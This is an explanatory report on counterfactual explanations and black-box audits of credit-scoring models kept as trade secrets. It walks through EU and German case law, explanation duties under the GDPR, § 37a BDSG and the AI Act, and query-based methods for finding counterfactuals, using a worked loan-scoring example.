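# Counterfactual explanations and black-box audits of models kept as trade secrets

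## The conflict between secret models and explanation rights

Banks, employers, insurers and telephone companies use automated systems to decide whom to lend to, hire or serve. The organisation that runs such a system often cannot or does not want to explain how a person's data led to a score or decision. One proposed remedy is a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the data would have to differ for the system to have given another result. For instance, the bank would have made the loan if the applicant's income had been higher. Producing this explanation requires only the system's inputs and outputs, so the model itself (the formula or trained program that turns data into a decision) can stay secret. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how much such an explanation is worth, and about when somebody other than the owner needs to examine the model.

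Suppose a lender scores loan applications with a very simple rule and approves any application that scores 5 or more:

Score = 2 × income (in units of €10,000) − 3 × missed payments

An applicant earns €30,000 a year and has missed one payment. Her score is 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3, and the lender turns her down. She would have scored 5 with an income of €40,000, or 6 with no missed payment. Either change would have led to approval, so each gives a counterfactual explanation. Real scoring models use many more variables, but a simple rule makes it easy to see what each party knows.

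*Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), which covers consumer credit in the European Union (EU), gives people the right to "a clear and comprehensible explanation" of a creditworthiness assessment, including its logic, when the lender uses automated processing. France's version of these rules took effect on 20 November 2026, according to Service Public's *Consumer credit* (2025), a French government guide. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, contains an older right to information about the logic of fully automated decisions. The controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to process the personal data, must provide this information.

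In Austria, a mobile operator refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had "equal weighting" in the score. When the data protection authority ordered it to explain the logic of the assessment, the agency went to court and argued that a protected trade secret excused it from telling her more. The dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

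### What counts as a trade secret, and why owners keep it

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), information is a trade secret if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It is secret. People in the circles that normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily obtain it, either "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components".
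2. It has commercial value because it is secret.
3. The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps, under the circumstances, to keep it secret.

The phrase about configuration matters a good deal for scoring models, because a model's inputs can be common knowledge while the numbers 2, 3 and 5 in its formula still qualify as a trade secret. Every lender knows that income and missed payments are related to repayment, but outsiders do not know that this lender lets €15,000 of extra income make up for one missed payment. The condition about reasonable steps also gives an owner a motive to resist disclosure, since a lender that sent its formula to every refused applicant would have trouble arguing later that it had tried to protect it.

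Companies that keep their models secret worry that rivals will copy them. In the recitals to the directive, the European Union says that businesses use confidentiality to stay competitive and value it as much as patents. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, add that owners also fear gaming by applicants and must consider other people's privacy. Gaming means changing the data without changing what the data stand for. Someone who borrows from a relative to cover an instalment on the due date keeps a clean record without becoming any likelier to repay. Privacy is a concern when an explanation draws on other customers' records. In the Austrian case, an expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to give CK a list of the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could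 check her own against them. Such a list may contain other people's personal data.

Companies sometimes disclose how their models work despite these worries. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, now publishes the twelve criteria behind its new score and advertises the score as completely transparent. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that it replaces the bureau's earlier basic score and that consumers can work out their own result. Scoring people is SCHUFA's business, yet it evidently judged publication acceptable. Secrecy is therefore a commercial choice, at least for scores this simple. An owner whose advantage lies in a large model that was expensive to train has more to lose by publishing it.

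### The argument for explaining from the outside

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wrote while lawyers were still arguing over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. They thought it contained no binding one, a reading the Court of Justice has since rejected, but their proposal does not depend on the point. They started from what the person affected by a decision wants an explanation for, and named three aims: to understand why the decision came out as it did, to have grounds for contesting it, and to find out what to change to get a better result next time. They argued that none of these aims requires the algorithm's internal logic, which most people in the debate had assumed an explanation must convey.

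The refused applicant shows how this is meant to work. Once she hears that €40,000 would have been enough, she understands that her income counted against her and by how much. A tour of the model's internals might well teach her less. The neural networks of 2017 already had more than ten million parameters, and Wachter and colleagues set that figure beside the roughly seven items that a person can hold in working memory. (The lender's one-line formula would be no trouble to read, so this part of the argument gets stronger as models get bigger.)

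To contest the decision, she can compare the income on file with her payslips, or find out whether the missed payment was the bank's own mistake. Without a counterfactual, she might have to check everything the lender holds on her, possibly tens of thousands of items, because as Wachter and colleagues read the GDPR, a controller need not identify the records that mattered most. If the data are right, she can judge whether to reapply after a pay rise. This works only if the lender still uses the same rule when she reapplies, so Wachter and colleagues suggested that a controller could freeze the model for her or promise by contract to honour the counterfactual for a fixed period.

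A counterfactual explanation doesn't require the model's internals, because whether it is true depends only on the model's inputs and outputs. If *f* is the model and *x* is the person's data, the explanation has the form *f*(*x*) = *p* and *f*(*x*′) = *p*′, where *x*′ is the same data with a few values changed. For the applicant, *f*(3, 1) = 3 and *f*(4, 1) = 5. Ideally *x*′ is as close to *x* as possible, but Wachter and colleagues often prefer several different counterfactuals to the single closest one, because the person may be unable to make the smallest change.

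Such a statement discloses no weights and no other customer's data, and Wachter and colleagues concluded that it is less likely to infringe a trade secret. "Less likely" is about right, because the sentence about €40,000 still reveals a point at which the lender's decision changes.

The argument is hardest to sustain when the aim is to contest a decision, because a person can dispute either the facts or the standard applied to them. Wachter and colleagues accepted that an applicant might want to know why the system treats income as relevant, but thought she could contest the decision without knowing this. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, finds this kind of answer inadequate. He argues that technical explanations of credit scores can amount to a "regulatory fiction", formal compliance with little real effect, and that the lender also owes a legal justification.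 One of his own examples is more favourable to counterfactuals than his thesis is. A 55-year-old applicant learns that the bank would have approved the loan for someone aged 50 or younger. The applicant cannot act on this as advice, but it is excellent material for a discrimination complaint. Neither the counterfactual nor the model's weights would settle whether the bank was entitled to use age at all, so Górski's objection is fair but does not support disclosing the model's internals.

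### The argument against

A counterfactual explanation is a true statement about a model's outputs for two inputs. A sound model and an unsound one can both give those outputs and differ on all other inputs, so the explanation can't show whether the model is sound.

Suppose the lender's real rule also subtracts 4 points from anyone who lives in a certain district. An applicant from outside the district gets the same explanations as before, and they are still true. An applicant from inside it, with the same income and the same missed payment, scores −1. The lender can truthfully tell this person that an income of €60,000 would have led to approval, without mentioning the district.

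Something similar happened in Wachter and colleagues' own demonstration, in which a small neural network predicted law students' results from race, earlier grades and an entrance-test score. For two of the five students, the counterfactual that would have brought an average prediction was a higher test score together with being white, which plainly exposes the network's dependence on race. The counterfactuals for the other three students mentioned only the test score and gave a reader no reason to suspect that the same network used race.

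*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives general reasons why auditors need more than a system's inputs and outputs. Testers cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the outputs on them without fixing the underlying fault.

Even when nobody is hiding anything, a loan applicant will read more into a counterfactual than it contains, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. She will assume that earning more than the stated amount would also get her the loan, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. Both assumptions are correct for the rule in the example, but for a complicated model either could be false even though the counterfactual is formally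 correct. The applicant cannot tell which kind of model the bank uses.

### Levels of access

How thoroughly someone can check an explanation depends on what they can access. Casper and colleagues adapt their terms for types of access from software security and add two of their own, de facto white-box and outside-the-box access.

| Access | What it allows | With the loan rule |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sending inputs and seeing outputs, and nothing more | Submitting applications and reading "approved" or "refused" |
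| Grey-box | Seeing some internal information as well, such as a network's inner activity or the probabilities behind its output | Seeing that the missed payment took 3 points off |
| De facto white-box | Running any computation on the model, without copying its weights | Testing the rule in any way at all on the lender's own computer |
| White-box | Full access to weights and internal activity, including the ability to retrain the model | Reading the rule, copying it and changing it |
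| Outside-the-box | Seeing how people built and used the system: training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Reading the past loans behind the weights, and the memo on why a missed payment costs 3 points |

De facto white-box access would not protect this lender's secret, since an inspector could memorise the model's three numbers, though it makes sense for a model with millions of weights. An output-only method explains or tests a model using only its inputs and outputs, so it needs only black-box access. Most outside evaluators of AI systems currently have only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

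Other papers define the access levels differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines grey-box access as having the logs, prompts and other records of a deployed system without the underlying model's weights. Its definition of white-box access includes the training data, which Casper and colleagues classify as outside-the-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) ties each level of model access to an amount of background information, from minimal to comprehensive. Readers therefore learn very little from an auditor's report of "grey-box access" unless it lists what the auditor could access. Casper and colleagues' division is more useful in trade-secret disputes because it separates the weights from the documentation, and an owner may be willing to disclose only one of them.

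### What the applicant sees and what a checker sees

Arguments about secret models often confuse what the recipient of an explanation should see with what the person who produces or checks it may see. Wachter and colleagues were writing about recipients and Casper and colleagues about auditors, so both can be right. The lender has white-box access to its own model and can use all of it to calculate the €40,000 figure, then send the applicant one sentence. A regulator could read the weights and tell her only that the sentence is correct. In practice, regulators seldom start with white-box access; *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* gives the owner as the typical investigator with white-box access and the outside regulator as the typical one with black-box access.

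The expert in Vienna in effect gave both roles to CK. The expert thought the agency should give her the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The Vienna court believed that no one could verify what the agency had told her without this information. It had good reason to want verification, because the information CK received showed that she had very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

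The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a formula alone would not give CK an intelligible explanation. It also ruled that the agency must show any information it claims is secret to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much CK may see. The GDPR binds the staff of data protection authorities to professional secrecy, so a lender can show them its formula without making it public.

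## What the law requires the explanation to contain

CK's claim rested on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles a person subject to automated decision-making to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the GDPR does not define. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether it covers a long list of items, including the variables behind the rating, the influence of each one and the origin of the data. The Court's judgment of 27 February 2025 is now the starting point for anyone who owes or wants an explanation in the EU, and one paragraph of it comes close to describing a counterfactual.

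### The European ruling

The Court of Justice first looked at the word "meaningful" in the GDPR. The English and German words can mean either easy to understand or worth having, while their equivalents in other language versions mean useful, relevant or important. The court decided that these meanings complement each other, so an explanation has to be readable and have some substance.

The judges then considered the purpose of the information required by Article 15(1)(h). Article 22 gives people the right to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision, although neither Article 15 nor Article 22 uses the word "explanation". The judges concluded from this purpose and the recital that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right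 to an explanation" of how the mechanism behind the decision works and of the result it produced.

The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, and under paragraph 61 of the judgment it must let her understand which of her data the controller used. This duty applies however complicated the system is, so a lender must give its applicants an explanation whether it uses a one-line formula or a large neural network.

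The judges ruled that neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. This helps owners as well as applicants. If sending the formula would not meet the duty, a credit agency has a good argument that it need not send the formula at all, and the judges relied on official guidelines under which a controller does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. However, most applicants could follow the loan rule in the earlier example, "2 × income − 3 × missed payments", and nothing in the judgment suggests that a formula this simple would be a bad explanation.

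Paragraph 62 matters most for counterfactuals. There the judges said that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. "An income of €40,000 would have led to approval" is an explanation of this kind. Controllers should read the paragraph cautiously, because the word "could" leaves the matter to the national court and the judges offered variations as one possibility among others. They also called such information "sufficiently transparent and intelligible", which is about whether CK could follow it. They did not say that it would give her everything the agency owed her, such as the list of data it had used. The formal ruling at the end of the judgment repeats the duty to explain procedure and principles but does not mention variations.

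Austria's data protection act favoured Dun & Bradstreet because it excluded access, as a rule, where access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a member state cannot settle the outcome in advance, because the authority or court that receives the alleged secret must weigh the interests in each case. The Court took this procedure from its 2023 ruling on personal data as evidence in litigation, which accepted that a court may need to see the data before deciding how much to pass to the other side. It gave little guidance on what the result should be, but the decision must be proportionate, and the GDPR's preamble rules out refusing the person all information.

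Controllers therefore have a reason to favor counterfactuals. If the sentence about €40,000 is a complete answer, the lender can withhold everything else without showing it to an authority. If the lender also owes the applicant its model's weights, it must either disclose them or submit them to an authority for balancing.

### Whether a score is a decision

The duty in Article 15(1)(h) covers automated decisions, and credit bureaus used to say they made none. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, describes how banks in Germany referred people with poor scores to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a non-binding probability and that the bank had made the decision.

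The Court of Justice addressed this on 7 December 2023 in another SCHUFA case, C-634/21. According to vzbv (2026), the German federation of consumer organisations, the court ruled that a score counts as an automated decision under Article 22 if it is decisive for whether a company concludes a contract. The bureau then owes the explanation. It makes sense to put the duty on the bureau, because the bank often has only the bureau's score and could not explain the model behind it.

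The ruling left refused customers with the problem of showing that the score was decisive when they could not see how the bank made its decision. German courts disagreed about this for almost three years.

### The SCHUFA judgments of October 2026

In 2014, Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), ruled under older data protection law that the credit bureau SCHUFA had to tell people what data it held about them but could keep the composition of its score formula as a business secret. On 21 October 2026, the court decided four SCHUFA cases under the GDPR, numbered I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the legal reasoning is almost identical in all four.

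Each claimant had received a letter from SCHUFA in 2023 listing their stored data and the scores that SCHUFA had sent to companies over the previous twelve months. The letter also gave a risk rating for each type of data, including past payment defaults, recent credit activity, the volume of credit in use and the length of the person's credit history. According to *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), SCHUFA had put the probability that one claimant would meet his obligations at anything from 2.13% to 22.43% for enquiries by the same bank, and his letter did not explain the differences.

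The Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the criteria that most strongly influenced the score, and to explain how informative the score was. It did not order SCHUFA to disclose the algorithm. SCHUFA appealed, and the BGH set aside the orders in all four cases and sent the cases back to Dresden, though its reasoning was much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result.

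SCHUFA won because the BGH disagreed with the Dresden court, which had thought it irrelevant whether the score had harmed the claimants. A person can demand an explanation of the calculation only if a third party relied mainly on the score in deciding whether to conclude, perform or end a contract. This right does not depend on whether the automated decision was lawful. SCHUFA also calculates a "base score", which it says it produces only for the person's own information and never sends to companies. If the Dresden court finds this is true, nobody can demand an explanation of the base score under Article 15(1)(h).

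The BGH then made it much easier for people to prove that a score was decisive. A claimant needs to show that the bureau sent a score to a company, and that the company or an affiliate made an unfavourable contract decision at around the same time. A court will then presume that the score was behind the decision unless the bureau casts doubt on this. Hubrig calls this presumption the "lightning and thunder" rule. The BGH based it on the principle that people must be able to enforce their EU rights in practice, and expressly rejected the stricter standards of six higher regional courts. SCHUFA's side pointed out that banking law obliges banks to assess creditworthiness themselves, but this did not overcome the presumption because, in the BGH's view, the obligation does not show how much weight banks give the score in practice.

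If the score was decisive, the 2023 letters were inadequate. Pfitzer reports that the BGH requires SCHUFA to explain:

- the criteria by which it arrives at its rating for each type of data
- how it weighs the types of data against each other
- obvious puzzles, such as scores that differ widely from one another

SCHUFA had argued in general terms that such explanations would reveal a trade secret. The BGH rejected this because even a real trade secret is not absolutely protected and is subject to the same balancing. Like the Court of Justice, it did not require a complex formula or an account of each step. So the bureau can probably keep its exact coefficients secret, but it must disclose which factors count for more and which for less.

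Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects to the condition that a person must first suffer a concrete disadvantage. She thinks the BGH has reduced a right of informational self-determination to a way of limiting damage after the fact. The GDPR's wording supports the BGH well, because Article 15(1)(h) guarantees information about the logic "at least" where there is an automated decision, and there is no decision until a company uses the score. But the condition makes counterfactuals less useful to the people they are meant to help. Under this reading, someone who plans to apply for a mortgage next year and wants to know now what to change would have to be turned down first.

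### How far the duty to explain weighting goes

A lower court, a regional court in Bavaria, had already taken a stricter line in a claim against a credit bureau (LG Bayreuth, *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025*, 2025). According to the editors' headnotes, the court held that the explanation must cover which input data affect a score, in what way and with what weight, that general statements about the basis of the calculation are not enough, and that the bureau cannot withhold these details as a business secret. Also according to the headnotes, people may be able to claim damages when opaque automated processing leaves them feeling powerless.

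The Bayreuth court requires more detail than the BGH, because its wording concerns individual inputs and the BGH's concerns types of data. In the loan example, a lender following Bayreuth would probably have to say that a missed payment lowers the score as much as €15,000 of income raises it. A lender following the BGH might only have to say that payment history counts for more than income and explain how it rates a payment history as good or bad. The BGH is the higher court, so its version is likely to prevail. The Bayreuth court's flat statement about secrecy is also hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice, which requires case-by-case balancing. Since that rule stops national law from deciding in advance that secrecy always prevails, it should also stop a court from assuming that it never does.

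German legislators have meanwhile written their own answer. A new § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act (Bundesdatenschutzgesetz, BDSG) came into force on 20 November 2026, as part of the act of 12 May 2026 in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026). The GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing but lets member states allow exceptions with safeguards, and § 37a is such an exception for scoring. The provision and the reasons for it appear in a committee report, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). Anyone who produces such a score must, on request, tell the person:

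1. which of her personal data and which criteria went into it
2. the weighting of the categories of criteria, and of the individual criteria relative to each other, that influence the score most strongly
3. how informative the particular score is (its *Aussagekraft*)
4. the scores produced and who received them

The phrases "most strongly" and *Aussagekraft* are nearly identical to the Dresden court's wording, which the BGH found too vague for a court order. The BGH also held that the GDPR gives people no right to learn how informative a score is. German law now gives them that right, but the wording is still vague. The committee suggested disclosing the Gini coefficient, which measures how well a scoring model ranks people who pay above people who don't. The coefficient is the same for everyone the model scores, so it gives only part of the information someone would need about their own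 score. The committee also wanted people to see how their scores compare with those of other parts of the population.

The provision also bans certain inputs, including age, sex, names, addresses, bank account transactions and data from social networks. The lender that secretly subtracts 4 points for living in a certain district would violate § 37a, and an honest list of criteria alone would expose this. In Górski's example, the applicant who would have got the loan at 50 would have direct evidence that the model used a forbidden input.

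It is less clear who can use the new right. The wording lets any scored person ask, whether or not a company has turned her down. But the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a joint position of Germany's data protection authorities, states that § 37a applies directly only to automated decisions under Article 22. The authorities believe that national rules going further, to regulate when scoring itself is lawful, would conflict with EU law. If courts agree, a person will still have to show that the score was decisive, and the BGH's presumption will matter under the new provision too.

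The committee did not expect the right to contest a score to create much work. It assumed that the companies concerned would receive a total of 8 million requests for information a year, that about 5% of people would get a less than positive answer, and that 5% of those would contest it. That makes 20,000 cases a year, and the committee allowed 15 minutes for each. A clerk will need software to draft the explanation in that time, which is another reason to expect companies to use counterfactuals.

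### Other duties and their dates

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive covers lenders themselves. According to the Austrian parliament, member states had to pass their legislation by 20 November 2025 and apply it from 20 November 2026. The consumer can ask for an explanation of the assessment, its logic and the risks of the processing, give her own view and request a review. She does not have to prove that the process was fully automated, so the directive is useful to someone whose application was handled by a clerk before it was refused.

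Article 86 of the EU's AI Act works in a similar way for a wider range of decisions. It covers high-risk AI systems on a list that includes many uses in recruitment, credit and access to essential services. A person seriously affected by a decision made using one of these systems can ask the deployer (the organisation using the system) to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already give the person such a right. The EU has postponed it from August 2026 to December 2027. The deployer may have bought the system from somebody else and have only black-box access to it, in which case it could be limited to output-only methods.

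In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to give specific reasons and to give the principal ones. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars stressing that this also applies to complex algorithms, but withdrew them in 2025. The act and the regulation did not change, so a lender with an opaque model must still give specific reasons. At state level, Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect in January 2027.

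| Duty | When it applies | What the person must get | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), since 2018 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied, and which data the controller used | Authority or court sees them and balances the interests |
| German § 37a BDSG, since 20 November 2026 | Scoring that amounts to an automated decision, on the authorities' reading | Data, criteria, main weightings, informativeness of the score, recipients | No exception in the provision |
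| Consumer Credit Directive, since 20 November 2026 | Creditworthiness assessment involving automated processing | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing | No special rule in the explanation clause |
| AI Act, Article 86, from December 2027 | Decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Exceptions only through other EU or national law |
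| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, since the 1970s | Refusal of credit, automated or not | Specific principal reasons | No exception for secret models |

### Whether a counterfactual is enough

Under the GDPR, a lender that sends only a counterfactual can point to paragraph 62. It has a weaker case under paragraph 61, because a counterfactual can leave out data that the lender used. For example, a search for single changes that lead to approval would not show the applicant that she lost 4 points for her district, since a different address alone would not have got her the loan. The lender can easily fix this by adding a list of the data it used, and would be unwise not to.

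Weighting is harder. Under the original rule, the applicant with €30,000 and one missed payment might learn that an income of €40,000 would have been just enough, and that a clean payment record at her present income would also have been enough. If each €10,000 of income adds *a* points and a missed payment deducts *b*, the first statement puts the pass mark at 4*a* − *b*. The second means that 3*a* is at least that much, so *b* is at least as large as *a*. She now knows that a missed payment lowers her score by at least as much as €10,000 of income raises it, but the effect could be exactly that large or ten times larger.

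A third statement determines the weighting. If the lender adds that with a clean record the applicant would have needed only €25,000, then 2.5*a* = 4*a* − *b*, so *b* = 1.5*a*. A missed payment weighs as much as €15,000 of income, exactly as in the rule. A few well-chosen counterfactuals can therefore convey a weighting, but they also reveal more of the model. The calculation depends on knowing that the rule adds up points in fixed proportions, which counterfactuals don't reveal. In a neural network, a missed payment might matter a great deal at €30,000 and hardly at all at €60,000. The three statements would then describe the trade-off for this applicant but could be wrong for another.

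One counterfactual is unlikely to satisfy the BGH, because the court requires SCHUFA to explain how it weighs types of data against each other. Several counterfactuals might, if SCHUFA also explained in words how it rates each type. They might still not explain why one man's probabilities ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for the same bank. A counterfactual changes the data and keeps the model fixed. If SCHUFA had used different scoring models for different enquiries, no change in his data would account for the gap, and SCHUFA would have to tell him about the models.

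A counterfactual does not satisfy § 37a, because the person must also learn how informative the score is and who received it. The Consumer Credit Directive requires an explanation of the logic and risks of the processing, and a counterfactual gives only part of the logic and nothing about the risks. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person had a say, whereas a counterfactual for the model describes only what the model would have recommended. If a bank clerk refuses a loan after seeing a poor score, a better score might not have changed the clerk's mind, and the bank still has to explain what part the score played.

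The American duty requires less detail than a counterfactual gives. Regulation B's official commentary does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "income" and "payment history" can be enough without any figures. But a counterfactual may name the wrong factor. Under one method the commentary accepts, the lender compares the applicant with people who only just passed and reports the factors on which she fell furthest behind them. Suppose these people earn €31,000 on average and have missed an average of 0.4 payments, which gives them an average score of 6.2 − 1.2 = 5. The applicant is 0.2 points behind them on income and 1.8 points behind on missed payments. Her missed payment is therefore the principal reason for the refusal, and a lender that told her only that she would have passed with an income of €40,000 would have left it out.

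## How to produce a counterfactual explanation without opening the model

The applicant with an income of €30,000 and one missed payment would have got her loan with an income of €40,000 or with a clean payment record. A lender that reports only one of these in practice picks it with a program that searches for the smallest change leading to approval. Euros and missed payments have no natural common scale, so whoever sets up the program has to define "smallest", and that definition largely determines which change the lender reports to the applicant.

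### The 2017 search

Wachter and colleagues adapted their method from the way engineers train models. During training, a program adjusts the model's weights until the outputs fit the training data. To find a counterfactual, the program keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead. It looks for the *x*′ that minimises

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *y*′ is the output the person wants, and *d* is the distance between her real data *x* and the changed data *x*′. The first term grows as the output gets further from *y*′, the second grows with the size of the change, and λ sets the balance between them. When λ is small, the best solution barely changes the data and misses the target, so the program solves the problem repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until the output is close enough to *y*′.

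In the loan example, the target is a score of 5. Suppose the program does not change the missed payment and counts €15,000 of income as one unit of distance. If income rises by *t* times €10,000, the program minimises λ(2*t* − 2)² + *t*/1.5, which is smallest at *t* = 1 − 1/(12λ).

| λ | Income found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | €31,667 | 3.33 |
| 1 | €39,167 | 4.83 |
| 10 | €39,917 | 4.98 |
| 100 | €39,992 | 4.998 |

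The income approaches €40,000 without reaching it, and the lender would still refuse someone who earned €39,992. The lender should therefore round the figure up and run the result through the model before writing to the applicant.

With a neural network, the search can also get stuck at a point where every small step makes the result worse, even though a better one exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues therefore started each search from several random points and kept the best result. The other results can serve as alternative counterfactuals.

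They ran the search with ADAM, a standard training algorithm. ADAM uses gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each input changes slightly, and the usual way to compute gradients for a neural network requires its weights. So the black box in their title was closed only to the person receiving the explanation, and whoever produced the explanation could see inside it. This isn't a problem for a lender explaining its own model. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) treats full access as the more realistic assumption for people producing explanations, and black-box access as more typical of attackers.

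### How to measure a change

Wachter and colleagues suggest scaling each feature by its median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much the feature typically varies. To calculate it, take the median across customers, note how far each customer is from it, and take the median of those gaps. If five customers earn €20,000, €25,000, €40,000, €55,000 and €70,000, the median is €40,000, the gaps are €20,000, €15,000, zero, €15,000 and €30,000, and the MAD is €15,000. The distance is the sum of all the changes, each divided by the MAD of its feature *k*:

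*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

A given change therefore counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. One millionaire among the customers hardly affects the MAD but would sharply increase the standard deviation.

The formula adds up absolute changes, which keeps the number of changed features low. If it added up squares, two changes of one unit would add up to 1 + 1 = 2 and a single change of two units would count as 4, so the program would spread small changes over many features. With absolute values, both options add up to 2, so spreading the change doesn't reduce the total. The program can then put the whole change into the feature that moves the score furthest per unit of distance, which keeps the applicant's explanation short.

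Suppose the MAD of missed payments is 1. If the MAD of income is €15,000, an extra €10,000 is a distance of 0.67 and removing the missed payment is a distance of 1, so the program reports the income. If the MAD of income is €5,000, the same €10,000 is a distance of 2 and the program reports the missed payment. The applicant and the scoring rule are the same in both cases, and only the lender's other customers differ. The lender also chooses which customers to include. Incomes probably vary less among approved borrowers than among everyone who applied, so including only approved borrowers could be enough to switch the explanation from income to the missed payment.

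*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) criticises the idea that the training data alone can put features on a common scale. The loan example supports this criticism, since the spread of other people's incomes is a poor guide to how hard it would be for this applicant to earn €10,000 more. The formula also breaks down when more than half of the customers share the same value, because the MAD is then zero. This is likely to happen with missed payments, since most borrowers have none, and the lender would then have to choose a scale by hand.

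### The law school example

Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on their network for law students, which had two hidden layers of 20 neurons and 941 weights. It predicted first-year results on a scale where 0 was average, and the data recorded white students as 0 and black students as 1. For each of five students they searched for data that would bring the prediction to 0. These are the results for a black student with a prediction of −0.77:

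| Distance | Earlier grade average | Entrance test | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (actual data) | 3.3 | 28.0 | 1 |
| Squared changes, no scaling | 3.5 | 28.1 | −0.3 |
| The same, with race limited to 0 or 1 | 5.3 | 28.9 | 0 |
| Squared changes scaled by standard deviation, race limited | 3.4 | 33.4 | 0 |
| Absolute changes scaled by MAD, race limited | 3.3 | 33.5 | 0 |

A race value of −0.3 is meaningless, as is the 0.9 that another student got. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran each search twice, once with race held at 0 and once at 1, and kept the nearer result. The race values then made sense, but the grade averages did not, with values of 5.3, 8.4 and −1.6. Without scaling, one grade point counts the same as one test point, although grade averages span a much narrower range. Scaling by the standard deviation made the grade averages realistic, and the MAD version left them unchanged.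 The student's explanation became a test score of 33.5 and being white.

The loan example can also produce an impossible fraction. Cutting missed payments from one to one-third gives a score of exactly 5 and, with an income MAD of €15,000, is exactly as near as the pay rise. The program might therefore suggest this change unless someone restricts it to whole numbers of missed payments.

### Searching with queries alone

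Some producers of counterfactual explanations cannot access the model's weights. In *ACE*, Guerrero and Rojas (2025) describe a bank that uses another company's model, sees only "approved" or "refused", and may have to pay for each query. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field, divides methods into those that need the model's complete internals, those that need gradients and those that need only predictions. The last group works on any kind of model.

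A simple search starts with one person the model approves and one it refuses, and tests the point halfway between them. Suppose the bank knows that the model refuses an income of €30,000 and approves €60,000, both with one missed payment. It tries €45,000 (approved), then €37,500 (refused), €41,250 (approved) and €39,375 (refused). Nine queries locate the decision boundary to within €100. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) applies this halving to many pairs of points and picks the boundary point nearest to the person. It also tries testing a grid of possible inputs, but this quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. A grid with 100 values per feature takes 10,000 queries for two features and ten thousand trillion for eight.

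Growing Spheres, an older method, tests random points in ever wider shells around the person's data until one gets a different decision. Guerrero and Rojas's program uses fewer queries. It starts with about 30 and fits a statistical model that estimates how likely any input is to be approved and how uncertain that estimate is. It then queries the point expected to improve most on the best counterfactual so far, updates the estimates and repeats. On German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records, it needed 73 queries on average, compared with 1,006 for BayCon and 1,502 for MOC, two other query-only methods, and 3,575 for Growing Spheres.

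Guerrero and Rojas's method used fewer queries than BayCon but found more distant counterfactuals. When they explained one German Credit applicant's result 100 times, BayCon changed one feature by one unit every time, while their method's counterfactuals were on average more than seven units away. However, BayCon's suggestions looked much less like real loan records. A bank that pays a few cents per query should probably run the extra thousand queries BayCon needs and also check the results for realism.

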